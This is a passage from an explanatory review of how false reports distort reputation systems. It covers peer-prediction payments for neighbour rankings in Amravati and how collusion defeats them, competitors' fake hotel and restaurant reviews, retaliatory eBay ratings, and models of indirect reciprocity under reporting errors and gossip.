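Ana's payment has two parts. The first is the score for her own prediction of what Dev will report. The second is the score for Carla's prediction of Dev's report, after the organiser shifts it by a fixed amount, say 20 percentage points. He raises it if Ana said "strong" and lowers it if she said "weak".

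Suppose half of all businesses are strong and each neighbour's private impression is right 80% of the time. Ana has a good impression of Ben, so she thinks there is an 80% chance that his business is strong. The chance that another neighbour also has a good impression is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If her own impression were bad, that chance would be 32%. If Carla and Dev are honest, Ana can expect the following scores for her opinion.

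| Carla's impression | Chance | Carla's prediction | Chance that Dev says "strong" | Ana says "strong" | Ana says "weak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 68% | 68% | 76% | 0.807 | 0.739 |
| Bad | 32% | 32% | 50% | 0.750 | 0.606 |
| Average | | | 68% | 0.788 | 0.696 |

Ana does better by telling the truth, whatever Carla thinks. Carla made her prediction without knowing Ana's impression, and a good impression is evidence that more people will say "strong" than Carla expects. An honest report therefore moves Carla's prediction in the right direction, while a false one moves it the wrong way and lowers Ana's score by 0.092 points on average. Ana would still predict Dev's report honestly, because her score for that prediction does not depend on her own opinion.

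Hussam and colleagues list the assumptions behind this result. Reporters must agree on how common strong businesses are and how reliable people's impressions are. A good impression must lead a reporter to expect more good reports from others. Reporters must care about their average payment, not its risk. Even then, honest reporting is only one possible equilibrium, meaning that it is Ana's best reply if the others are honest.

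The second assumption can fail when a reporter knows something that nobody else does. Suppose Ben has told only Ana that he is about to lose his main customer. She knows his business is weak, but still expects the others to say "strong", so the scheme pays her to agree with them.

Participants in Amravati ranked about five people, so the researchers treated each ranking as 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain person came first. To predict the others' answers, each participant divided 20 coins among the possible ranks for every neighbour. Many participants had little experience with numbers, so the surveyors didn't explain the formula and told them only that they could do no better than tell the truth. According to the appendix, Rigol and Roth had tested this approach in 2017 with similar people. It improved accuracy about as much as paying people for answers that later proved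 correct, which is easy to explain.

### When the grant is worth more than the payment

The scheme makes Ana honest if the payment is all she cares about. Once her report can affect who receives a grant, she also has something to gain from lying. A selfish reporter tells the truth only if

expected loss of payment from lying > expected gain from steering the grant

Both sides can be put into rupees. Let *M* be what the organiser pays per point, and *d* the amount by which he shifts the prediction. Let *p* be the chance that another reporter says "strong" when Ana's own impression is good, and *q* the chance when it is bad. The expected losses are then:

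- For calling a good business weak: 4*Md*(1 − *p*)(*p* − *q*)
- For calling a bad business strong: 4*Mdq*(*p* − *q*)

With *d* = 0.2, *p* = 0.68 and *q* = 0.32, both equal 0.092*M*. Now suppose that slandering Ben raises Ana's chance of winning 6,000 rupees. The table shows how much the organiser must pay to keep her honest. An honest reporter scores 1.57 points on average from the two parts together.

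| Rise in Ana's chance of winning | Gain from the lie | Rupees per point needed | Average payment per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 6 | 65 | about 100 |
| 1 percentage point | 60 | 650 | about 1,020 |
| 10 percentage points | 600 | 6,510 | about 10,200 |

In the last row, one honest report costs more than the grant. Most of this money doesn't encourage honesty, because Ana would earn it even if she lied. The organiser can deduct a fixed sum from every payment without changing the incentive, but he still pays about 5,300 rupees on average if he deducts as much as he can without ever charging an honest reporter. An impartial mechanism, under which Ana's report could not affect her own chance of a grant, would remove her gain from slandering Ben, though not from helping a cousin.

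By these formulas, Ana loses almost nothing by lying if impressions are almost random, because *p* and *q* are then nearly equal and she can infer little about anyone else's opinion from her own. She also loses less when everyone knows the facts. With *p* at 95% and *q* at 5%, the expected loss falls from 0.092 to 0.036 points, because Carla's prediction is usually close to the truth already and Ana's impression adds little to it. An organiser who asks close neighbours about something obvious would therefore have to pay more per point to deter lying.

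### Why small payments could still work

The payments in Amravati averaged about 25 rupees per question, less than half a percent of the grant. They could still have worked, partly because each reporter had little influence over who won. The researchers awarded only one extra ticket per question. In a group of five with one grant, this raised the chance of winning from 20 in 100 to 21 in 101, an increase worth about 48 rupees. But the participants did not know how many extra tickets there would be and may have imagined a much larger effect.

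Even so, a reporter would have to multiply the value of the tickets by the chance that her ranking decided who got them. Suppose she thinks the tickets would raise her cousin's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and that her ranking has a one in ten chance of deciding whether he gets them. Her lie is worth 30 rupees to him on average. If she values his money half as much as her own, it is worth 15 rupees to her. If she would also give up 10 rupees to avoid lying, a payment scheme that puts just over 5 rupees at risk will keep her honest. The restraint of the envelope stuffers and tomato packers suggests that many people place some value on honesty.

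The surveyors never explained the payment formula, so participants responded to what they thought a lie would cost them, which they may have overestimated. Hussam and colleagues expect repeated use to make people more honest, because they would learn from experience that the truth pays best. But if a lie could bring someone a large grant, people might instead learn that the payment lost by lying is small by comparison.

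The payments may also have worked for reasons unrelated to the incentive to lie. Only the paid groups had to predict how others would rank each person, which could have made them think harder about their own answers. Greater care is a plausible explanation if payments doubled accuracy even without stakes, as in the 2020 analysis. But the results in the appendix suggest that payments helped only with stakes, which fits better with fewer deliberate lies.

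If payments do work, they are cheap. The researchers paid a total of 17,000 rupees for truthful answers to the question about returns, or about 38 rupees for each of the roughly 450 grants. Only half of the participants received these payments, so paying everyone would have cost about twice as much, or little more than 1% of each grant.

### Reporters who agree on a lie

Peer prediction depends on most reporters being honest, because it can only compare reports with each other. Suppose Ana, Carla, Dev and Eva all think well of Ben but agree to call him weak, and each predicts that nobody will say "strong". Their predictions are exactly right and earn 1 point each. The organiser then shifts a prediction of 0% up or down by 20 points. The formula treats either result as equally wrong and awards 0.96 points. Each liar therefore earns 1.96 points, while honest reporters average 1.57. If Eva breaks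 the agreement and says "strong", she earns no more than the liars do, so any gain from harming Ben, however small, is enough to keep her in the agreement.

Ana can gain from lying with just one accomplice. Suppose only Carla agrees to call Ben weak, while Dev and Eva are honest, and the organiser picks at random whose report to score Ana's against. If he picks Dev or Eva, lying lowers Ana's score by 0.092 points on average, as before. If he picks Carla, who is certain to say "weak", Ana scores about 0.45 points more by lying than by telling the truth. Carla is picked one time in three, so lying gains Ana about 0.09 points on average, even if she has no interest in the grant. Under these assumptions, lying raises her expected score when the chance of being scored against an accomplice exceeds about 17%. Raising the payment per point makes the problem worse, because it also raises the reward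 for successful collusion.

Hussam and colleagues tried to prevent such agreements. They didn't tell participants beforehand what the meeting was about, and the screens kept neighbours from conferring while they ranked each other. A lender who used the method every year would lose the advantage of surprise. Public reporting could also help the colluders, since each could check that the others had kept their promise.

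## Businesses that post false reviews of competitors

The researchers in Amravati knew who had written each ranking, but anyone can post on an open review site. A traveller who reads about dirty sheets at a hotel can't tell whether the complaint comes from a guest or the owner of a competing hotel.

The simplest defence against false reports is to discount messages from known competitors, as investors in the Queensland trust game could. Readers of anonymous reviews cannot tell which ones come from competitors, so they can only trust all of them a little less, which also reduces the influence of honest customers. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, contrast such reviews with advertising, where people know the seller is behind the message and can allow for it.

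A business gains from falsely criticizing a competitor if customers who avoid the competitor might come to it instead. This is usually true of two hotels on the same street, but it may not be true of two books on the same subject, because a reader who enjoys one might also buy the other.

Businesses can also post false reviews praising themselves. In 2004, an error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the names of its book reviewers, and some were the books' own authors and publishers. Catching a business that posts false criticism of a rival is harder, since several competitors may have had the same motive. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore looked for places where negative reviews were more common than they should have been, rather than trying to identify individual fake reviews.

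### Comparing two hotel sites

In October 2011, the researchers collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in medium-sized and large US cities from TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor after ticking a box declaring that they had no connection with the hotel. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night there through its site in the previous six months. A fake review on Expedia therefore required a credit card payment, which left a record of who had paid.

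If competitors post fake reviews, a hotel with another hotel nearby should have more bad reviews than an isolated one, and this difference should appear mainly on TripAdvisor rather than Expedia. Both comparisons are needed because hotels with close neighbours might really be worse, and TripAdvisor's users might be harder to please. One- and two-star reviews made up 25% of the average hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia.

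An invented example shows how combining the two comparisons deals with both problems.

| Share of one- and two-star reviews | TripAdvisor | Expedia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with a close neighbour | 27% | 15% | 12 points |
| Isolated hotel | 23% | 13% | 10 points |

The first hotel is slightly worse, and guests on both sites notice, so subtracting one site's figure from the other's removes the difference in quality. TripAdvisor's users are harsher on both hotels, so subtracting the isolated hotel's difference between the sites removes the effect of that harshness. Neither quality nor harshness explains the remaining 2 percentage points.

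The real estimate was very similar. Having another hotel within half a kilometre raised the share of bad reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, by 1.9 percentage points. The margin of error for this estimate extends almost to zero, but the results became clearer when the researchers also considered who owned the neighbouring hotel.

### Which neighbours posted more

A company with many hotels has more to lose by cheating than an owner with one. A false review of a competitor helps only the company's hotel next door, but if the site catches the company, the penalty may affect all its hotels. For example, after an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland asked staff for favourable reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on the hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the same group. An owner with a single hotel risks only that one, and keeps the profit from any extra bookings.

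Mayzlin and colleagues therefore expected false criticism to be most common for hotels next to independent hotels with small owners. The table shows the estimated increase in the share of bad reviews compared with an isolated hotel. The figure for large owners is the sum of the published estimates.

| Nearest competitor | Increase in bad reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia |
|---|---|
| Independent hotel with a small owner | 4.7 points |
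| Chain hotel with a small owner | 3.0 points |
| Chain hotel with a large owner | 0.4 points |

An average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, about 30 of them bad. An increase of 4.7 percentage points amounts to roughly six more bad reviews, which the researchers attribute to competitors. That figure is the difference between two kinds of location, so it doesn't measure the total number of fake reviews on the site.

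The role of ownership makes innocent explanations less likely. Guests on TripAdvisor might mind the noise of a busy hotel district more than guests on Expedia do, but they would hardly mind it more because the hotel next door had a small owner. They usually couldn't tell who owned it, since many owners run hotels under the names of well-known chains. The basic estimate rose slightly when the researchers adjusted for each hotel's age, class and type of location.

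Some tests gave weaker results. When the researchers counted only one-star reviews, the effect of having any neighbour was about a third as large and no longer statistically significant, although the type of neighbour still mattered. Hotels with neighbours didn't have more reviews from accounts that had posted only once, the easiest kind to fake. TripAdvisor may have removed many of these, or competitors may have used more convincing accounts. A comparison with a third site, Orbitz, showed a similar pattern, but some effects were smaller.

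The evidence that hotels praise themselves is weaker. Independent hotels with small owners had about seven more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than chain hotels with large owners, again relative to Expedia. But this comparison depends on the hotel's own characteristics, and TripAdvisor's users may just like small independent hotels more. When the researchers adjusted for other features of the hotels, these estimates fell by about half, while the corresponding estimates for false criticism mostly stayed about the same or grew.

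### Why honest hotels can't easily stop

Mayzlin and colleagues also present a model in which two hotels can each inflate their own reviews and deflate the other's. The amount by which a hotel deflates its competitor's reviews is

false criticism = *p* / (2γ*t*)

Here *p* is the hotel's price, γ (gamma) measures how quickly the expected penalty grows with each false review, and *t* measures how strongly guests prefer one hotel's style or location to the other's. If *p* is $100, *t* is 50 and γ is 0.1, the hotel makes its competitor look $10 a night less valuable than it is. Doubling γ to 0.2 halves this to $5. False criticism also falls as *t* rises, because guests with strong preferences are harder to win over.

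The model assumes that travellers know how much cheating to expect. Suppose both hotels are worth $150 a night, and each uses fake reviews to add $10 to its own apparent value and take $10 off the other's. The lies cancel out, and travellers correctly value both hotels at $150. But if the first hotel stops cheating, its apparent value falls to $140 and its competitor's rises to $160. Travellers who still expect both to cheat assume the lies cancel out and accept these figures, so the honest hotel seems to be worth $20 less than an equally good competitor. Each hotel therefore keeps posting fake reviews, even though travellers aren't misled when both do it.

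Real travellers probably can't make such precise allowances. They would need to know which hotels have unscrupulous neighbours, and they mostly can't see who owns a hotel. If they discount bad reviews by the same amount everywhere, they will underrate the hotels that competitors have targeted and overrate those that deserve their bad reviews. The study can't show how many bookings hotels lose through such mistakes, because it has no data on what travellers chose after reading the reviews.

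### Restaurant reviews that Yelp filtered

A review site can flag individual reviews using information that outside researchers lack. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied restaurant reviews that Yelp's algorithm had filtered out as suspicious. These made up roughly 16% of all restaurant reviews and tended to be more extreme than the others.

Restaurants were more likely to receive suspicious negative reviews when competition increased, which matches the results for hotels. Suspicious positive reviews depended more on the restaurant's own circumstances. Luca and Zervas conclude that restaurants were more likely to post fake reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains were less likely to post them, since they benefit less from Yelp.

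A fake review moves a business's average rating more when the business has few reviews. If a restaurant's reviews average three stars, a fake five-star review raises the average to 3.4 if there were four reviews before it, but only to 3.02 if there were 99. For the same reason, a new restaurant is an easy target for a competitor's fake one-star review.

A filtered review isn't necessarily fake, which is the weakness of this method. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 reviews are fake, and the filter catches 70 of them but also flags 90 of the 900 honest ones. It removes 160 reviews, or 16%, even though only 10% of all reviews are fake. Most of the reviews it removes are honest. Other combinations of errors would give the same total, so we can't infer how common fraud is from the 16% figure.

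Such errors matter less for the results on competition if they are equally common everywhere. But they could mislead if, for instance, a new restaurant attracted customers who rarely post reviews and the filter treated inexperienced reviewers as suspicious. The finding that filtered reviews are more extreme would also mean little if the filter flagged reviews for being extreme.

Luca and Zervas therefore also examined businesses that a Yelp sting operation had caught trying to obtain fake reviews. This evidence doesn't depend on the filter, and it supported their main results. The hotel study doesn't depend on a filter either, so a shared mistake is unlikely to explain why both studies reached the same conclusion about competition. But neither study directly observed competitors writing the negative reviews.

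### Retaliation between buyers and sellers on eBay

Allowing only real customers to post would keep out most competitors, but customers can have their own reasons to distort a report. eBay originally let members rate anyone, but since about 2000 it has let only the two parties to a transaction rate each other. A buyer and a seller don't compete, and neither gains directly from making the other look bad, but *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) found that buyers' and sellers' ratings were distorting each other.

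The figures here come from the manuscript version, *Engineering Trust* (2012), which draws on about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. After each transaction, the buyer and the seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. The site published each rating immediately, so whoever waited to rate could see the other's rating and respond to it.

About 70% of traders left a rating. If they had decided independently, both parties would have left one in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. Sellers left a rating 87% of the time when the buyer had already left one, and 51% of the time when the buyer had not.

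Many of these exchanges were probably harmless thanks for good ratings, but the timing of bad ratings suggests retaliation. When both parties left a bad rating, the seller left theirs second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer had just given them one, but took about three days if the buyer's rating was positive. Buyers seem to have anticipated this, since when only the buyer left a bad rating, they had usually waited until the seller had given a good one and could no longer retaliate.

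The correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. A deal that goes wrong can leave both sides honestly dissatisfied, which would also make their ratings similar, but it would not explain why the correlation depended so much on who rated first.

A seller who gives a bad rating to a buyer who paid promptly is making a false report. When a buyer stays silent to avoid retaliation, the seller's record becomes misleading even though the buyer has reported nothing false. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions, but in a sample from eBay's US site, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. Many mildly dissatisfied buyers might have given a good rating anyway, so fear of retaliation may explain only part of this gap.

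### What blind and one-sided ratings changed

Bolton and colleagues considered two remedies. In a blind system, the site publishes ratings only after both parties have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed, so neither can base their rating on the other's. In a one-sided system, only the buyer rates the seller. Both systems prevent people from retaliating with a bad rating, but they also prevent people from rewarding a good one, which might lead people to leave fewer ratings.

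Other markets already used such systems.

| Market | System | Transactions rated by the buyer | Buyers' ratings that were unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay, United States | Open, both sides | 75% | 1.4% |
| eBay, Germany | Open, both sides | 77% | 1.9% |
| MercadoLivre, Brazil | Blind, both sides | 71% | 18.7% |
| Amazon, Germany | One-sided | About 41% | 4.1% (three stars or fewer) |

Brazilian buyers left ratings almost as often as eBay's users elsewhere, but were far more critical. But deliveries may have been less reliable in Brazil, or people there may have had different rating habits. Amazon's five-star scale also makes its figure hard to compare with the others.

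RentACoder, a site where customers hired programmers, provides a better test because it switched from open to blind ratings in 2005 and otherwise stayed much the same. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from an average of 0.62 to 0.21. Programmers received fewer ratings and customers received slightly more, but average ratings did not change significantly. The switch stopped people from matching each other's ratings, but there is no clear sign that customers had been hiding bad experiences.

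Bolton and colleagues therefore also ran laboratory markets, where they could change the rating system and keep everything else the same. They reported that changing how ratings reached the other side of a trade led to more accurate information, more trust and more efficient trade.

In 2007, eBay added one-sided ratings alongside its existing ones. Buyers could rate sellers in more detail without the seller seeing what an individual buyer had written. An unhappy buyer could then give a good public rating to be safe and an honest one in private. Experienced users could learn to rely on the one-sided ratings, but newcomers might be confused when the two kinds differed.

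Rules meant to settle disputes can also bring back retaliation. eBay let a buyer and a seller withdraw their ratings if both agreed, which gave the seller another reason to answer a bad rating with a bad rating, because the seller could then offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same. In laboratory markets, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, found that the option to withdraw ratings made them less honest and reduced trust. Some buyers limited the damage by refusing to bargain over their ratings. Bolton, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets*, also warn that common withdrawal rules can backfire in this way.

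Anonymity protects honest buyers from angry sellers, but it also protects competitors who pose as customers. A site can avoid some of this conflict by verifying reviewers' identities without revealing them to the businesses they review.

### Legal rules and public warnings

Regulators have mostly tried to make reviewers disclose their interests or to stop them from posting fake reviews. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2009 guidelines required online reviewers to disclose any material connection to a product's maker, and in 2024 the commission adopted a rule against fake consumer reviews. In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority instead acted against a review site's claims. It ruled in 2012 that TripAdvisor must stop promising "honest, real, or trusted" reviews because it couldn't assure consumers that all of them were genuine.

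A disclosure rule does little to stop a competitor who intends to deceive, because admitting the connection would defeat the purpose of the review. A ban may deter the competitor if the penalty and the chance of getting caught are high enough.

Sites can also impose penalties. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (2026) describes public alerts on Yelp and TripAdvisor, which tell users that the site has caught a business trying to manipulate its reviews. In the model of two hotels, alerts raise γ and so reduce cheating. But they are probably easier to use against businesses that praise themselves, because the business that benefits from fake praise is the obvious suspect, whereas fake criticism may benefit every competitor in the area. If a site doesn't trace reviews to their source, a business could post obviously fake praise of a competitor to trigger an alert against it.

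### What verified purchases prevent

Requiring reviewers to make a purchase makes false criticism expensive. To post six negative reviews of a $100-a-night hotel, a competitor would have to spend $600 on bookings, and most of that money would go to the hotel it wanted to harm. It would also have to avoid leaving a suspicious pattern of payments. The requirement is less effective against self-praise, because a hotel that books its own empty rooms gets most of the money back. It also deters false criticism less when the product is cheap, since a café can review a competitor for the price of a cup of coffee.

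Mayzlin and colleagues conclude that verification reduces fake reviews but also leaves a site with fewer reviews overall. The average hotel in their study had 42 reviews on Expedia, which required verification, and 120 on TripAdvisor, which did not, though the two sites also differed in other ways. When a hotel has fewer reviews, each fake one that gets through has more influence. A single one-star review would have lowered the average hotel's rating by about 0.07 stars on Expedia, compared with 0.02 on TripAdvisor. Orbitz accepted both verified and unverified reviews and labeled the verified ones. This keeps more information, but the site must still decide whether unverified reviews should count towards a hotel's average.

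A verified purchase proves that a transaction took place, but not whether the customer is telling the truth, was paid for the review or fears the seller's response. Blind ratings can remove that fear, but a competitor can still pay for a room and post a false review.

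## Indirect reciprocity when false reports are random errors

In a community where people help only those with a good reputation, a false report can harm people other than its target. Anyone who refuses to help the slandered person may get a bad name for refusing, and others may then refuse to help them. Theorists of indirect reciprocity have worked out how many false reports such a community can withstand. Most of their models treat false reports as accidents that happen at a fixed rate.

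### Why it matters whom a person refused

These models usually use the donation game, with cost *c* and larger benefit *b*. In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund proposed image scoring, a simple way of judging donors. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues explain in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* that a person's score rises when they help and falls when they refuse, and that people help only those whose score is high enough.

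This rule's weakness is that any refusal lowers the donor's score, no matter who needed the help. Suppose helping costs 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient. Ben has just refused to help Carla, who always helps others, and Ana must decide whether to help him. By refusing, she saves 1 but lowers her score, and if Dev then refuses to help her, she loses 3, so she does better by helping Ben. If everyone reasons like this, Ben gets help however he behaves, and nobody has a reason to help.

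Accidents also reduce cooperation. If Ana means to help Carla but fails, Dev refuses to help Ana, Eva refuses to help Dev, and so on, although Dev and Eva only followed the rule. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites theoretical studies in which image scoring could not keep cooperation stable once people made such mistakes.

A better assessment rule also considers the recipient's reputation. The table compares image scoring with three rules that do this.

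| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, Ana can refuse to help Ben and keep her good reputation, because his is bad. She would lose it if she refused Carla, whose reputation is good. Ana saves 1 by refusing Ben and still gets her 3 from Dev, so she has no reason to help people who don't help others. Under Stern Judging, but not Simple Standing, donors get a bad reputation for helping someone who has one. Under Shunning, Ana gets a bad reputation whether or not she helps Ben.

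### The leading eight

In 2004 and 2006, Ohtsuki and Iwasa published a systematic search for rules that sustain cooperation. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) describes the search as pairing 16 ways of deciding whom to help with 256 assessment rules, which gave 4,096 combinations. The assessment rules could consider the donor's action, the donor's previous reputation and the recipient's reputation. Only eight combinations both produced high levels of cooperation and ensured that people who behaved differently did no better. These combinations, known as the leading eight, agree on most points.

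| Donor | Recipient | What the donor should do | Reputation after helping | Reputation after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Varies | Varies | Varies |

The leading eight differ in three judgements, each with two possible outcomes, which gives eight combinations. These judgements determine whether a bad donor should help a bad recipient. She should help only if helping would restore her reputation and refusing would not. Simple Standing and Stern Judging are among the leading eight. Image scoring and Shunning are not, because under those two rules no refusal counts as justified.

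According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, people's behaviour generally fits the principles behind the leading eight. But the evidence is mixed on whether people approve of someone who refuses to help a bad recipient.

Peña and colleagues extended the search to 1,048,576 combinations and to other two-player games in which mutual cooperation is best for the pair. In the most stable and cooperative combinations, people gain a good reputation by doing exactly what the community's rule requires. Only two of the leading eight, Stern Judging and one other, meet this standard.

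Both searches assume public assessment, in which a single observer judges each action and everyone adopts that judgement. Nobody in these models chooses what to tell others, so people can change whom they help but not what the community hears about anyone. The observer may make mistakes, and the main results of Peña and colleagues assume that 2% of judgements are wrong, about a tenth of the rate at which investors in the Queensland trust game misreported to one another even without a bonus for beating rivals.

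### How many errors cooperation can survive

A simplified calculation shows the effect of higher error rates. Suppose Ana can help someone with a good reputation. The next donor hears a report about her and helps her only if it says that she helped. A share *e* of all reports, chosen at random, are false.

- If Ana helps, she pays *c* and gets the benefit *b* with probability 1 − *e*. She can expect (1 − *e*)*b* − *c*.
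- If Ana refuses, she gets the benefit only when the report is wrong. She can expect *eb*.

Helping pays when the first amount is larger than the second, which means that

(1 − 2*e*)*b* > *c*

Errors count twice because they deprive helpers of a reward and give it to people who refused to help. If the benefit is three times the cost, *e* must stay below one third. The table shows how large the benefit must be at other error rates.

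| Share of reports reversed | Benefit must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04 times the cost |
| 10% | 1.25 times the cost |
| 20% | 1.67 times the cost |
| 43% | 7.1 times the cost |
| 50% | No benefit is large enough |

This calculation ignores everything that happens after Ana's next chance to receive help, but *Exact conditions* gives the same threshold for Stern Judging in a model where people play many rounds and mistaken judgements are the only errors. In that model, a person is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient in each game, so on average she is a recipient once before she next acts as a donor and gets a new reputation. A good reputation is therefore worth exactly one benefit, as in the simpler calculation.

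The same cut-off appears in a model by Schmid and colleagues in which people can rely on their own experience or on information about how others were treated. If *e* is below the cut-off, information about how others were treated can sustain cooperation among people who meet too rarely for their own experience to sustain it, while above the cut-off, their own experience works better.

The error rates of 20% and 43% are roughly the rates at which investors in Queensland lied when there was no rivalry and when they wrote to competitors, respectively. These rates are upper bounds for *e* because some of the lies may be exaggerations, which don't reverse the target's standing. If half of the lies were exaggerations, *e* would be 10% without rivalry and 21.5% with it, and the benefit would have to exceed 1.25 and 1.75 times the cost. The harm competition does to cooperation therefore depends heavily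 on which kinds of lies people tell.

The damage from false reports also depends on whether they all go in one direction. Let *x* be the share of helpers whom reporters falsely criticise and *y* the share of refusers whom they falsely praise. Helping brings a net gain when (1 − *x* − *y*)*b* exceeds *c*. A community in which 40% of helpers are slandered but nobody gets false praise therefore needs the same benefit as one in which 20% of all reports are wrong. Reporters who compete with the target gain only from slander, so by this calculation they do half as much damage as reporters who slander helpers equally often and falsely praise refusers at the same rate.

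### When people disagree about who is good

Under public assessment, a false report misleads everyone in the same way. If the whole community wrongly believes that Ben is bad, Ana can refuse to help him and everyone will approve. Ben loses help he deserved, but the mistake doesn't damage Ana's reputation.

Under private assessment, each observer forms their own opinion. Suppose Ana thinks Ben is bad, but Carla thinks he is good. When Ana refuses to help Ben, Carla thinks the refusal is unjustified and concludes that Ana is bad. Dev, who still thinks well of Ana, then helps her, and under Stern Judging Carla thinks worse of him too.

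A small error rate can therefore destroy a community's reputations. Suppose everyone follows Stern Judging, starts with a good opinion of everyone else and independently misjudges 2% of actions. Unless they make a mistake, observers approve of a donor when they agree with her about the recipient. If a share *r* of all opinions are good, two people agree with probability

*r*² + (1 − *r*)²

If everyone reassesses everyone else in each round, the share of good opinions falls from 100% to 98%, 94%, 88%, 77%, 64%, 54% and finally 50%. Under public assessment it would stay at 98%.

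At 50%, someone who never helps has a good reputation as often as someone who follows the rule, because any given observer considers about half of the people he refuses to be bad. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, state that under Stern Judging with private opinions, defection is the only stable outcome, however large the benefit of helping. By contrast, the simplified threshold implies that a community with 2% errors needs a benefit only slightly larger than the cost.

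Communities may also fall between these extremes, for example when people share opinions within separate groups. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) finds that average reputations fall quickly as the number of groups increases. With a benefit of twice the cost and 2% errors, too many groups can destabilise cooperation under Stern Judging and Shunning, while Simple Standing keeps it stable with any number of groups. A forgiving rule is safer here because observers don't judge a donor badly for helping someone they think badly of.

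In another intermediate case, an observer tells everybody the same thing, but some people misunderstand it. Rauwolf, Mitchell and Bryson (2015), in *Value Homophily Benefits Cooperation but Motivates Employing Incorrect Social Information*, simulated this case with 100 agents over 500 generations. After each donation, a share *e* of the population received the opposite of the observer's judgement. With a benefit of five times the cost, cooperation broke down when *e* reached about 20%, whereas the simplified threshold would allow 40%.

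The difference arises because observers and donors can disagree about the recipient. When Rauwolf and colleagues had each donor judged by an observer who shared her opinion of the recipient, cooperation survived until *e* was about 40%. Their equations for this case reduce exactly to (1 − 2*e*)*b* > *c*. The simplified threshold therefore overstates the error rate that cooperation can survive when observers and donors often disagree, even if it uses the correct share of false reports.

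In the same simulations, agents could gain by acting on a report they knew to be false. Some agents always knew what a recipient's reputation should have been and acted on that knowledge. They did worse than agents who followed the gossip when the people judging donors usually shared the community's mistaken opinion. If Ana knows that Ben is good but her neighbours think he is bad, she damages her own reputation by helping him. Correcting the report privately for Ana does not remove this risk if the people who judge her still believe it.

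### How much gossip restores agreement

Kawakatsu and colleagues modelled how people might come to agree by talking. First, everyone privately observes one randomly chosen action by each donor and forms an opinion. A period of gossip follows, and then the cycle starts again. People can exchange opinions in two ways:

- **Gossip with peers:** In each round, everyone asks a randomly chosen person about each target and adopts that person's opinion.
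- **Gossip with one source:** The whole community has the same randomly chosen source. Each person adopts the source's opinion of a target with probability *Q*, and otherwise keeps their own.

Copying produces agreement without making opinions more accurate. Suppose 80 out of 100 people think well of Ben and everyone keeps copying someone at random. Some opinions disappear by chance because nobody copies them, until only one person's original opinion remains. There is an 80% chance that everyone ends up thinking Ben is good and a 20% chance that they all think he is bad.

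In the model, the amount of gossip, τ (tau), is the number of rounds divided by the number of people. Gossip with peers multiplies disagreement by exp(−τ), so 40 rounds among 100 people reduce it by about a third. Gossip with one source multiplies disagreement by 1 − *Q*², so the two processes have the same effect when τ = −ln(1 − *Q*²).

Two conditions must hold for cooperation to be stable under Stern Judging. Let *R* be *b*/*c*, let *u* be the chance that an observer misjudges an action, and let *v* be the chance that a donor fails to help when she means to. The benefit must be large enough for cooperation to work if everyone agreed:

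*R* > *R*₀, where *R*₀ = 1 / [(1 − 2*u*)(1 − *v*)]

There must also be enough gossip:

τ > ln{ [2 − *R* / (*R* − 1/(2(1 − *u*)))] × *R* / (*R* − *R*₀) }

The table gives the results of this formula when both error rates are 2%.

| Benefit divided by cost | Minimum τ | Rounds of gossip among 100 people | Equivalent chance of asking one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 51 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 34 | 54% |
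| 3 | 0.21 | 21 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.12 | 12 | 33% |

Less gossip is needed when helping is more valuable, but some is always necessary. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) derives the same minimum amount of gossip from a more general model.

Twenty-one rounds may be a lot to expect. Each person in a group of 100 would have to ask 21 others about every member before the next round of observations. In a group of 1,000, each would have to ask roughly 210 others. A single source is more practical in a large community because the required chance of consulting it doesn't depend on the community's size.

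The minimum amount of gossip also guarantees only that a few defectors can't take over. When the benefit of helping is three times the cost, the equations imply that only about 60% of people's opinions of each other are good at this minimum, so people often refuse to help one another. With unlimited gossip, the share rises to 96%. If too few people follow the rule at the start, a community can still end up with nobody helping, even when gossip is well above the minimum.

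### When biased gossip helps

Kawakatsu and colleagues then allowed opinions to change as people passed them on. Someone who hears that Ben is good may believe he is bad, or the reverse. When both mistakes are equally likely, the community needs more gossip to keep cooperation stable. The benefit of helping must also be larger, even if gossip continues indefinitely, because each exchange can add errors.

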